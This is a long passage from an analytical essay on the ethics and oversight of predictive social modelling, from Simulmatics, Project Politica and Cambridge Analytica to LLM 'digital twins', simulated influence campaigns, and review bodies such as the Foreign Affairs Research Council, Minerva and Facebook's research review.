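The Zurich researchers had to talk to people to deceive them, but a campaign or an army that only wants to know how people would react may be able to work from existing records without contacting anyone. Nobody is then asked for anything they could refuse, so it is hard to say what consent would mean.

The Common Rule mostly does not cover such work. Under the rule, people are human subjects if a researcher interacts with them or uses private information that identifies them. A model built from anonymous survey totals therefore has no human subjects, however many people it describes. The rule also tells review boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study finds.

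People can have grounds for complaint about a model even if nobody contacted them. Individual harm is a setback to one identifiable person, for instance when an officer detains a man because software ranked him as a likely insurgent. Group harm falls on people because they belong to a modelled population, and it can affect members whose own data nobody used. People can also lose control of their data without suffering a setback, as when a campaign uses a woman's answers to a health survey to guess how she votes but then leaves her alone.

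Consent protects fairly well against individual harm and loss of control, since each person can agree or refuse, but it protects poorly against group harm. If a hundred villagers share their data and nine hundred refuse, a modeller can still learn a good deal about the nine hundred.

### Simulmatics and its voter types

In 1959 a group of leading social scientists founded the Simulmatics Corporation to predict human behaviour by computer. One founder called the venture "a kind of Manhattan Project gamble in politics". They used old opinion polls to sort American voters into 480 types and estimated how each type would respond to an issue. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, the types later appeared in the appendix to a novel.

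The company advised John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign. According to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, it urged him not to play down his Catholicism and to take a stronger stand on civil rights, and later claimed to have helped him win. Newspapers called the computer his "secret weapon". The Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* describes the effect on the election as overstated.

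The Computer History Museum's *The People Machine* recounts that the reports caused a brief public relations disaster for the campaign, partly because people disliked a method that "categorized" them "like things". They objected to the sorting itself, since nobody had shown that it hurt anyone. The reports' advice was arguably good for voters, who heard a candidate speak more openly about his religion.

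Simulmatics earned money in most years from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to Digital Trends, the company later worked on a project against communism in Vietnam, claimed it could predict race riots, and went bankrupt in August 1970. This work was much more dangerous than election advice, because a campaign that misjudges a type of voter loses votes, while police who trust a false riot forecast may turn up in force in a peaceful neighbourhood.

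### Politica and the Chilean coup

In July 1965, McNamara cancelled Camelot, which had planned to predict revolutions. By October, Abt Associates of Cambridge, Massachusetts, an ARPA contractor, was testing Politica, a game with a similar purpose. The company's president, Clark Abt, had been a consultant to Camelot.

*COCON-Counterconspiracy (Politica)* (Gordon, Blaxall and colleagues, 1966) describes a game played by about forty people in several rooms, with each room representing a region of an invented Latin American country. Every player received a role, a personality profile, play money and a power rating between 10 and 150. When players clashed, an umpire added up the ratings on each side, and the higher total won. Players could strike, bribe, lie and revolt, and twenty-five minutes of play represented about three months. The designers hoped to find the variables "decisive for the description,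 indication, prediction, and control" of revolutionary conflict.

The players included Abt's staff, American students and Washington officials. The designers didn't need to question any Latin Americans, so they avoided the kind of contact that had exposed Camelot.

After two plays set in a country called Grenadilla, the designers concluded that no government could last without the support of almost the whole army. That conclusion came partly from their rules, which let the army revolt on its own initiative and gave soldiers more fighting strength per head than civilians. The game ended with an elected president when one garrison started out loyal to a right-wing plotter, but close to civil war when two did. The designers took this sensitivity as a sign that the game was well balanced, but it is also a reason not to use such a game for forecasting, because an analyst would have to know the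 loyalties of every garrison in the real country.

*Project Camelot and Chile* reprints a passage by Ellen Herman, a historian who traced Camelot's influence on Cold War psychology. She wrote that the results of Politica, the game that succeeded Camelot, "eventually gave the green light" to American policy makers who favoured killing Salvador Allende, Chile's elected president, and overthrowing his government. On her account, the game had predicted that Chile would remain stable after a military takeover and Allende's death. If she is right, Politica contributed to the 1973 coup and the thousands of political murders and disappearances that followed.

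The evidence for this is thin. Herman's source is Daniel Del Solar, as cited in Carol Cina's 1981 doctoral dissertation. Del Solar co-wrote the 1966 report with five others, so he was in a good position to know what the game did, but that would not tell him why officials acted as they did seven years later.

The 1966 report also fits Herman's account poorly. She describes a computer simulation loaded with data on hundreds of variables in a given country, but Gordon and colleagues described a game for human players. They thought a computer version was feasible, and that the main obstacle was uncertainty about what caused what. The report's three countries are imaginary, but in two further games Defense and State Department staff played out "a current situation" in a real country, which the report does not name. It could have been Chile, but a game about current events in 1966 could not have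 tested the effects of killing President Allende, who took office in November 1970. Someone would have had to adapt Politica and run it again later, and Herman cites no record of this.

American officials would have wanted Allende gone without a game. In December 1975, Senate investigators published an account of ten years of covert operations in Chile, including efforts to foster "a coup climate" that would keep Allende from winning, taking office or governing successfully (National Security Archive, 2025). The policy already existed, although a forecast of stability might have reassured someone.

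In 1974, well before Cina's dissertation, a magazine of the North American Congress on Latin America had already called Politica "a computer-planned coup d'état". Politica's link to Camelot is solid, since the two shared a consultant, a purpose and Defense Department funding, but the evidence linking Politica to the coup is one man's reported statement.

Politica is still a useful case because it used no personal data from Chileans and named no real person. Objections about individual harm or loss of control don't apply to the version in the 1966 report. Any complaint against that version has to be about groups, which brings it close to Galtung's argument about Camelot that a foreign army was rehearsing how to manage other people's politics.

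### Project Cambridge

In 1969 Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned a joint ARPA-funded project to develop computer methods for social science. The proposed budget was $7.69 million over five years. Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist who had worked with Simulmatics, helped write the proposal. He had also tried out and commented on a second set of counterinsurgency games, according to Abt Associates' *Counter-Insurgency Game Design Feasibility and Evaluation Study*.

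The Harvard Crimson (1969) called the project one of the most controversial issues on campus that autumn. The newspaper also suggested why ARPA was interested: "Perhaps computers would work where foreign data-gathering had failed." After Camelot, a method that needed no field office was clearly attractive.

Radical students said the project would help the government suppress national liberation movements. The organisers of one rally at Harvard, attended by about 300 people, demanded the project's "total dismemberment", according to a report archived by the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line. Some professors objected to how Harvard was deciding whether to join. Magalif (1969), in *Faculty Had to Fight to Discuss Defense-Tied Cambridge Project*, reported that a subcommittee had voted 5–3 in favour of joining, and that only protests from a few colleagues had kept the university from joining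 before the full faculty discussed it.

Harvard cut its official ties with the project, but its professors did not. The Harvard Crimson later counted 42 Harvard social scientists who had received a total of $434,728 through it. Lennihan (1971), in *Social Science for Social Control?*, found the project still running on $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department, though most people who remembered it didn't know it continued.

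The protesters objected mainly to tools, since the project's official purpose was to improve methods, not to study any one country. A letter to The Harvard Crimson made their best case. Its writer accepted that the discoveries of social science are knowledge, not weapons, but pointed out that few people have the means to use that knowledge. The Black Panthers might learn as much as the government from Pool's research on propaganda in communist and poor countries, but they could do much less with it. This is a good argument about Pool's research but a weaker one about general methods of data analysis, which have since spread to almost anyone with a computer.

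### Cambridge Analytica

*History Does Not Compute*, Kramer's review of Lepore's book, notes that she calls Simulmatics "Cold War America's Cambridge Analytica". Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked on Republican campaigns in the United States, including Donald Trump's in 2016. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, collected Facebook data for the company through a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about their users' friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who installed the app.

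The 270,000 people who took the quiz had agreed to share some data, but the US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived them, because the app promised not to collect names or other identifying information and then collected it. Their friends had not agreed to share any data and did not know that the quiz existed.

Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, said in 2016 that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. After an investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner told Parliament in October 2020 that most of the company's methods were well known and used commonly available technology. The company's own staff had doubted whether the results were reliable. The Commissioner also found that the company had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries. Neither regulator established that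 its profiles had changed anyone's vote.

The exposure of the data collection in March 2018 nevertheless caused an enormous outcry, and the company closed within two months. Some of the anger rested on the belief that the profiles had swung elections, which the findings undercut. The findings do not address the other complaint, that people had lost control of their data. Nix's boast also helped turn the public against the company, since it had told its customers that it could do exactly what people feared.

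### How to build a simulated person

Simulmatics sorted voters into 480 types, whereas a language model can imitate a particular person. Researchers often call the result a digital twin. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the best-documented attempt in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since revised the paper with newer models.

The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to match the country in age, sex, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, asking about their life story and their views on current issues and following up on their answers. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money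 and took part in five experiments.

Next, the researchers built each profile by putting a participant's transcript, survey answers or both into a language model's instructions and telling the model to imitate that person. For comparison, they also built some simulations from demographic facts alone and others from a short paragraph each participant had written about themselves.

The researchers then asked the simulations the survey questions. Each profile left out that person's answer to the question being asked, and the researchers removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview.

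Finally, the researchers compared the simulated answers with the participants' real ones. People do not answer consistently, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later, and the agreement between their two sets of answers served as the benchmark.

| Method | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everybody the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
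| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Readers of the first version often remember that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as people's own second answers, a figure *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) also cites. A simulation from the interview alone got about seven in ten answers right, not 85 per cent, and a method that ignores individuals entirely gets about six in ten. Simulations based on demographics, the cheapest and most common kind, hardly improve on that.

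The gain from interviews is still impressive. The transcripts contained the answer to only about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in another four in ten. The model drew on general knowledge for its other correct answers. When the researchers deleted 80 per cent of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. It is uncomfortable that someone who talks about themselves for less than half an hour may therefore reveal answers to questions nobody has asked them. The most accurate model was trained on other people's answers, so one participant's honest answers helped to predict another's opinions.

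### Where the simulations fail

In the economic games, people decided how much money to share with or entrust to others. The simulations behaved too much like textbook profit-seekers, and giving them more background information did not help. Predicting the average choice for everyone was about as accurate as using the simulations. What people say about themselves seems to be of little help to a model in predicting what they do with money.

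Park and colleagues also found that the simulations exaggerated the effects of experiments. The median effect was 4.9 times too large even with the richest profiles, and 8.2 times too large with demographic facts alone. In one of the five experiments, real participants showed almost no effect, but simulations based on demographic facts showed a clear positive effect and simulations based on surveys showed a clear negative one.

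Simulated people also resemble each other too much. Peng and colleagues had found that digital twins lean towards stereotypes, and Park's group repeated their tests. A simulation built from demographic facts agreed with the actual person 61 per cent of the time, but with a generic simulation, given no information about anybody, 75 per cent of the time. Simulations built from the richer profiles agreed with the actual person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time.

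Other results are better. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted how Americans would respond to 476 experimental treatments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and it did as well on studies published after its training. In Park's five experiments the correlation was 0.92. So the simulations are good at predicting which of several messages will work best, but bad at predicting how well any of them will work. Scientists usually need to know the size of an effect, but a ranking may be enough for a propagandist choosing between slogans.

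*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that uses no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. In opinion surveys of a kind it had trained on, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time. On new questions, it misplaced about 4.7 per cent of answers, compared with 3.3 to 3.7 per cent for its commercial rivals. Because the model holds no individual records, the complaints about individual harm and lost control largely disappear, but it could still harm groups.

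*S$^2$-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million simulated personas calibrated on survey data. Having so many personas adds no information beyond what the surveys contained, so if the surveys missed a minority, the personas will misrepresent it.

### Simulated influence campaigns

Researchers have begun to run entire influence operations against simulated people. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) used 10 agents to promote a candidate and 40 to play ordinary users. They took the preferences of those 40 from real Twitter users who had posted around the 2020 American election. The real users lost a little control of their data, though it is hard to see how this hurt them.

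In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale. They simulated a social media platform with 10,000 "civilians" and compared runs with and without 1,000 AI accounts pushing a view. On a scale from 0 to 10 for each attitude, the campaigns raised the civilians' support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three shifts were statistically significant across 13 pairs of runs.

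Those shifts are weak evidence about real people. The researchers used the language model a second time to judge how persuasive each post was, then applied a formula they had written to move the civilian's score. The formula includes weights for trust in the source and for repetition, and different weights would have produced different shifts from the same posts. Statistical significance here means that the simulator gave consistent results. The researchers write that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion", that the model's judgements are not the truth, and that other language models might behave differently.

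Olejnik made bolder claims on his own website. In *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, he announced the "first fully autonomous information operation under controlled conditions" and wrote that the system could pursue any change in a population that somebody can represent and measure. The claim about autonomy may well be fair, because it concerns what the software did without a person choosing each step, not whether the simulated civilians resembled real people. The claim about pursuing any change is fair only inside the simulator.

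Defenders can use such a system to test whether a platform's moderation would slow a campaign, without exposing anyone to propaganda. An attacker could also use it to rehearse a campaign. Simulations are better at ranking messages than at measuring their effects, so a rehearsal might help the attacker choose between messages even though the estimated effects are unreliable.

### Is a prediction harmless until someone acts on it?

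Defenders of modelling can argue that producing a forecast does nothing to anyone. On this view, whoever later acts on the forecast is responsible for any wrong, and there are already laws against detaining innocent people or lying to voters. The strength of this argument depends on who commissions the forecast and what it is about.

The case for modelling people without contacting them is strongest for a market panel. If a food company asks a thousand simulated shoppers to choose between two cereals and the panel is wrong, the company loses money. The panel could well be wrong, because a model can infer one opinion from another more easily than one taste from another, as Nicole Meister, a Stanford researcher, explains in Miller's article. Somebody who likes war books may or may not like mysteries. Shoppers whose tastes the model oversimplifies may find fewer products that suit them, but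 this group harm is mild and competitors have a reason to correct it. The company doesn't seem to need anyone's consent if it builds the panel from published totals.

That changes if the shoppers are digital twins of real people. A person who agrees to a two-hour interview can decline a question or leave. But anyone can question her twin as often as they like and get answers, even to questions about her health or debts that she would have refused. She loses control of her data when someone asks the twin such a question, even if they never use the answer.

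The argument is only partly right for a simulated electorate. Testing speeches on simulated voters does no harm to real ones, who can vote against the campaign if they dislike the result. But the argument assumes that people can see what the campaign does later and object to it. If the campaign uses the forecast to send each group a different message, no voter will see enough to object. Replacing real voters with simulated ones does further harm. The errors in Pew's tests were uneven, so a party that stopped polling would misunderstand some groups more than others, and those groups would have no way of finding out.

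The argument fails for a simulated village under occupation. Suppose an army builds an agent for each of 400 adults from patrol reports and uses the agents to predict which adults would shelter insurgents. Suppose also that 8 of them would, and that the software is right about 90 per cent of those who would and 90 per cent of those who would not. That is far better than Park's simulations did on survey questions after two-hour interviews with willing participants. The software will name about 7 of the 8, along with about 39 of the 392 who would not, so more than four-fifths of the people on its list will be innocent.

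Making the list puts 39 innocent people at risk even before a patrol uses it. The army asked the question in order to use the answer, and the villagers have no court where they could challenge a wrong one. As with the village cards in Thailand, anyone who steals or inherits the list also learns whom to look for. Exposing people to a serious risk without good reason can wrong them even if they are never harmed. The army could perhaps justify the risk if the alternative were to search every house, but not by saying that it had only made a prediction.

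### Simulation as the ethical alternative

The strongest argument for simulated populations is that researchers can experiment on them without upsetting or deceiving real people. If Facebook had run its emotion experiment on simulated users, it would not have made anyone sadder. If the Reddit experiment had used them, no real person would have confided in an invented rape survivor. Mohsen Bayati, a Stanford professor who built a simulated population, says that it allows experiments "that you cannot ever do in the real world".

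*Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok, 2025) describes Kwok's work with Sadegh Shirani. They gave 20,000 agents profiles from census data, placed them in a network copied from Twitter, and replayed Facebook's 2010 voting experiment. As in the real experiment, a message that mentioned friends had a much larger effect than a plain reminder. But it raised the agents' turnout by 3.9 per cent, compared with about 0.4 per cent for real people. Shirani suspects that agents pay full attention to every message, while real users scroll on to other posts. The simulation also greatly understated how far the message spread through friends who had not seen it directly.

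Bayati and Shirani know that their figure was about ten times too high only because Facebook had already run the experiment on real users without asking them. Park's group could measure its errors only because 1,052 people had taken part in interviews, games and experiments. Simulation reduces the number of people a researcher must involve, but someone still has to check it against real people, and the ethical questions about that check remain.

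Simulation would also have been useless for the question Facebook's researchers asked. The main effects of the emotion experiment were about 0.02 standard deviations. Park's simulations from demographic facts and from surveys found effects that weren't there in an experiment where the real effect was 0.04, twice as large. A simulation of the News Feed might have shown that gloomy posts make people very unhappy, or that they cheer people up, and nobody could have told whether the result was right.

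Exaggerated effects can mislead even researchers who intend to run a real study afterwards. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of participants a study needs to detect it. If a simulation overstates an effect 4.9 times, a researcher who relies on it will recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. The study will then probably find nothing, and its participants will have given their time for no result.

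Researchers can sensibly use simulated participants without replacing real ones. Luke Hewitt, who worked on the GPT-4 test, told Miller he would simulate an experiment first and use the results to improve his own judgement, for example about how to word a question. David Broska, a sociologist at Stanford, runs a small study on both people and a model, checks how closely their answers agree, and relies on the cheap simulated answers only as far as the human ones support them. This could spare many people from a study that might distress them, though those in the small study would still have to agree to it.

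## Oversight after a scandal: whom it protected

Even Broska's method needs some real participants, and an American university would normally have a review board consider such a study before he recruited them. Policy makers created those boards after scandals. Camelot and Facebook's emotion experiment also each led to an overseer with authority to check other people's projects. Whom an overseer protects depends largely on whom it answers to, what it may refuse and what falls outside its review.

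### The Foreign Affairs Research Council

On 2 August 1965, less than four weeks after McNamara cancelled Camelot, President Lyndon Johnson directed Dean Rusk to "assure the propriety" of government-sponsored social research on foreign affairs. Rohde notes that Rusk's own department had written the directive. The department then set up the Foreign Affairs Research Council inside its intelligence bureau. The Council could review projects funded by the military, the CIA and other foreign affairs agencies if the work involved foreign travel, contact with foreigners or anything else "sensitive".

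All the Council's staff and advisers came from the State Department, and few had any training in social science. They considered the host country's political climate, the sensitivity of the subject, whether a military sponsor was appropriate and whether the project should be classified. Harm to the people studied does not appear among these considerations. A State Department official explained that clearance meant only that a project was "not likely to prove seriously embarrassing to the Government".

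In its first two years the Council reviewed 284 projects and refused six, about 2 per cent. That alone does not show that it was weak, because ethics boards also refuse few projects and mostly ask for changes instead. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) cites a study for the National Institutes of Health which found that boards rejected few proposals outright but approved fewer than 20 per cent as submitted. The Council likewise added conditions in 40 per cent of cases in its first year.

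An ethics board's changes are supposed to reduce the risk to participants, whereas the Council's were meant to protect the government from another Camelot. The Council typically required a higher level of classification, or closer coordination with American officials abroad. A classified project was less likely to leak, but the people under study were also less likely to learn that it existed. Sometimes the Council limited researchers' contact with foreigners, which may have spared a few people unwelcome visits from researchers, though that was not the aim.

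Embassies could be stricter. In July 1965, before the Council existed, Army-funded researchers studying "Communist subversion" in Latin American cities wanted to visit Rio de Janeiro, Bogotá and Caracas briefly. All three embassies objected. Lincoln Gordon, the ambassador to Brazil, warned that hostile newspapers would use the reports to suggest that the Marines were about to invade, and he got the Brazilian part of the project cancelled. The State Department asked the other two embassies to accept a visit limited to embassy grounds, because it did not want to seem negative about social research.

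The Council had no say over grants to universities or military research in the natural sciences, but many social scientists still regarded it as a censor. William Goode, the sociologist who had praised Camelot, wrote that scholars could not claim independence "if everyone knows that our research has been previously 'approved'". He had a point, because the American government's approval gave a villager in Peru no more reason to trust a visiting American.

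### Camelot under other names

The Army continued the research without waiting for the Council. On 9 July 1965, the day after Camelot was cancelled, SORO had a new task statement, "Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency". The Army told SORO that Camelot's objectives remained valid but that it must split the research into separate tasks, to be done by universities under subcontract or by research organisations in the countries concerned. Each proposal was to stress its own limited objective. Staff were to avoid catchy project names and write in "plain 25c words".

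In August, Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, ordered the armed services to classify documents that implied American involvement in another country's internal security. Individual studies could be public, he wrote, but "the connection with overall task objectives should not be published". He also suggested that research directors collect data at second or even third hand, through subcontractors. A Peruvian scholar hired this way could have answered every question truthfully without knowing what the Army wanted. Fuenzalida could read Camelot's aims aloud because SORO had printed them in a circular, and Brown's directive was meant to prevent such circulars.

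Brown also asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee of eminent scholars to advise him on making the research acceptable to foreign governments and academics. He told the Academy's president that the phrasing of a task could decide whether people accepted it. The Defense Department, the committee's main funder, paid more than $40,000 towards its first year. Ithiel de Sola Pool of Simulmatics was a member. The committee helped to protect scholars from State Department censorship, but it had no power to refuse anything, and the Defense Department had created it to help the research go ahead.

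Camelot's opponents got the Army to give up the single integrated project with its five country studies, and Congress briefly cut funding for social research. The Army also barred SORO's staff from discussing their work in public or contacting foreign scientists without permission, and several senior researchers resigned. Rohde writes that by the late 1960s the office was an "intellectual backwater". But the Pentagon's budgets soon began rising again, and in the 1968 fiscal year it had $27 million for foreign area research, compared with the State Department's $5 million.

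### Solovey's revolution and Rohde's files

Rohde found little sign of Mark Solovey's "epistemological revolution" in the years just after Camelot. Political scientists did not seriously discuss a code of ethics until February 1967, when two prominent members of their association turned out to have taken money from foundations accused of being CIA fronts. A year later their committee still thought a code premature. Even Galtung wrote that he saw "nothing wrong in general" with research sponsored by the Defense Department, and Marshall Sahlins, one of Camelot's harshest American critics, opposed binding rules for anthropologists.

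By 1971 many scholars had changed their minds. Anthropologists had banned secret research, and Harvard had refused official ties with Project Cambridge. Solovey could therefore be right that there was a revolution but wrong about when it happened and what caused it. The Vietnam War is a more likely cause, since opposition grew with the fighting, several years after the Camelot scandal. Rohde herself says that Camelot later came to stand for pretension and manipulation among American social scientists. They may have reinterpreted the scandal in light of the war.

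Her broader finding, that little changed in practice, is better supported because it rests on the Army's own instructions. It applies best to the first few years. The instructions cannot show what happened to the research after universities began to refuse it.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the contractors

Universities began to refuse military research at the end of the 1960s. Science for the People, an organisation of activist scientists that grew out of the protests, describes students and researchers challenging military work on campuses and at conferences. Congress then passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a military purpose. In the opinion article *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* (2025), Nicholas Evans dates the restrictions to 1969 and 1973. He says they pushed much of the Pentagon's basic research towards the National Science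 Foundation, which did not get enough extra money to sustain it.

*Retreating from Science*, an economics paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that political pressure cut military funding of university research by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and that the funding never fully recovered. The cuts left universities with fewer scientists, fewer doctoral students and less research. Young scientists who had Pentagon money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry.

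Most of that money had gone to physics, chemistry and engineering, so these figures are weak evidence about social scientists. The amendment's test would also have seemed odd to anyone worried about Camelot. It cut off research with no obvious military use, such as a general study of how people form opinions, but would easily have allowed a project to give the Army early warning of revolutions.

Meanwhile protests over Vietnam drove Camelot's old office, by then renamed, off the American University campus, and its contract with the university ended in 1969. According to Sztankai, the office was later taken over by the American Institutes for Research, the non-profit that had written the 1967 proposal for Thai villages. Rohde also traces a wider move to for-profit companies that had little connection with academic social science. Students who disliked a university's contract could occupy a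 building or lobby professors, but they could not put the same pressure on a contractor outside the university.

### Minerva, from 2008 to 2025

Robert Gates tried to bring the scholars back through the Minerva Research Initiative. When he announced it in April 2008, he promised "complete openness" and ruled out even "sensitive but unclassified" work. The National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies that later evaluated the programme, quote him urging the country to "again embrace eggheads and ideas". The programme began with $50 million, and the National Science Foundation helped to launch it.

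*As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (NPR, WGBH, 2020) calls Minerva "far more academic" than the Human Terrain System. Minerva made grants to university researchers, so the Common Rule covered their work with human subjects, and other scholars could read and criticise the results. That answered the complaint about secrecy but not Galtung's complaint about one-sided design, since the Pentagon still chose the topics. Redden (2020) reports critics' concern that Pentagon money had shaped what American social scientists study.

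The first attempt to end Minerva came in February 2020, when President Trump's budget proposed stopping 23 projects early. The Pentagon's basic research office was spending about $11.4 million on the programme that year. Nicholas Evans blames the attempt on an undersecretary who did not believe in the social sciences. Minerva survived. By Evans's account, the National Academies reviewed the programme that year, judged its research to be of high quality, and recommended better ways of getting the findings to people who could use them.

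The second attempt to end it succeeded. On 7 March 2025 the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Culls Social Science Research* (2025) announced the end of 91 studies, which it said would save more than $30 million in the first year. The department said it had to be careful with money and concentrate on military technology. *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, quotes Science magazine's report of a blunter statement by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that his department "does not do climate change crap". A further memo on 20 March ended $360 million of grants in social science and other fields, according to Coote's *Defense Dept. cuts $580M in funding deemed wasteful* (2025), written for the news agency UPI.

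Nicholas Evans calls Minerva's closure a mistake, but he is not a neutral witness, because he lost three projects, including one on AI policy. Still, none of the official reasons concerned consent, harm or the militarisation of universities. Minerva's academic critics had warned about militarisation for years, but they do not seem to have influenced the decision. The department scrapped open studies such as "Weaponized Conspiracies" in the same year that its Special Operations Command asked for AI to expand influence operations. The closure was a change of political priorities that left the public with less open research on persuasion.

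### Facebook's review group

In October 2014, three months after the outcry over the emotion experiment, Facebook's chief technology officer announced new rules in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014). He conceded that the company should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment, and that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the study. Facebook set up a panel of researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff to look closely at studies of particular groups of people or deeply personal matters such as emotions, and at any work with academics.

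As a side effect of that last condition, a study with a university partner would get more scrutiny than one on the same subject that Facebook ran alone, unless the subject was sensitive. Since academics usually want to publish, the rule added work to the kind of research outsiders were most likely to see.

Fox News' *Facebook tightens research guidelines* reported that there would be no outside review. An ethicist writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) asked whether the lawyers and policy staff had any training in research ethics, and whether a data scientist could appeal if the panel arbitrarily rejected a proposal. She feared that companies were copying the faults of university review boards, which sometimes block good studies and approve bad ones.

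The company gave more detail in 2016. According to *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016), every proposal went to a research lead trained in ethics, who could approve routine tests, such as a change to a button's colour, and sent sensitive ones to a group of five experts. Research could start only when the full group agreed that the benefits to Facebook, its users and society were clear and that the risks had been dealt with, so on paper each member had a veto. *Evolving the IRB* (Jackman and Kanerva) presented the process as academic review adapted to industry.

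The veto was weaker than it seems. All five members of the review group were Facebook employees, and the company declined to name them, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook Offers Details on How It Handles Research* (2016). Managers also decided which projects the group saw. At a meeting in Washington, the education researcher Rey Junco said the group needed somebody "who can't get fired", as MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You* reported. He also wanted more emphasis on consent, since Facebook still treated signing up for an account as agreement to research.

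Neither the 2014 announcement nor Jackman's account gives the number of studies the company refused or changed, so the group may have stopped dozens of bad experiments or none. The State Department's Council did a poor job of protecting the people it affected, but it printed its figures in a newsletter, which is how historians know about the six refusals.

### When the lawyers reviewed the research

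In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Six weeks later the company, by then called Meta, changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, according to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, a summary of Washington Post reporting.

Jason Sattizahn, who researched user safety at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee about his first surveys of virtual reality users, in which 44 per cent reported some harm in the previous three weeks (Sattizahn, 2025, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*). Harm caused anxiety or stress for 47 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men. He said that Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" to have. In written answers to senators, he added that lawyers had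 edited nearly every report he published inside the company after Haugen's disclosures (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025).

Five other current and former employees supported him with sworn declarations. *Former Meta researchers*, an AFP report, summarises their allegation that the lawyers wanted "plausible deniability" about harm to young users. Meta denied it. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Meta curbed research about VR safety risks to kids, whistleblowers say*, a spokeswoman called the claims a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and his colleagues had done many of those studies under the restrictions they were complaining about.

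The thousands of pages of documents that the researchers gave Congress could settle whether lawyers changed the findings, which the number of approved studies cannot. TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* quotes a part of Meta's policy that is not in dispute: company-wide requirements from 2023 that warned of risks from "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations". If the researchers are right, Meta's lawyers were applying much the same test as the State Department's Council, but to avoid embarrassing the company rather than the government.

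Meta's critics also point to Project Mercury, an older study for which the company worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to a court filing by American school districts that are suing Meta, people who left for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the work, saying that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study was a pilot and had failed to rule out expectation effects (Legal Reader). People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after leaving because they expect to.

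The phrase about the media narrative fits both explanations, since bad press could have created those expectations. Stone's objection is legitimate, but researchers usually respond to a flawed pilot on an important question by running a better study. The date also matters, because Meta stopped Project Mercury before Haugen leaked anything.

### University boards and the 2018 changes

University review boards also grew out of scandals. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them. Researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected patients with cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. The AAUP traces the boards to these cases. Policy makers required anyone who took federal money for research to meet moral standards, and left enforcement to a committee of at least five people at the researcher's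 own institution.

University review boards are not fully independent, because they have a stake in their own institution's success. But the rules require each board to have at least one member from outside the institution, and boards judge studies on risks to participants and on consent. A researcher cannot escape these rules by moving to another university that takes federal money.

The revised Common Rule, officially called the 2018 requirements, relaxed review for many behavioural studies. Most institutions had to comply from January 2019. A study of adults can now be exempt from full review if it uses a "benign behavioral intervention", meaning one that is brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to offend, embarrass or have lasting effects. Participants must agree in advance, and researchers may mislead them about the study's purpose only if they agreed knowing that this might happen.

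This seems a sensible trade-off. Psychologists who ask volunteers to solve puzzles no longer need review by a full committee, and volunteers keep the right to refuse. Neither Facebook's emotion experiment nor the Reddit experiment would have qualified, because nobody agreed in advance to take part. But the rule does not specify who at an institution decides whether an intervention is harmless, and the researcher may be the person most inclined to think it is.

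The departments published their draft in September 2015, more than a year after the Facebook scandal, yet the final rule did not cover experiments like Facebook's. Extending it to companies that use their own money would probably have needed an act of Congress.

### Does exposure make things worse?

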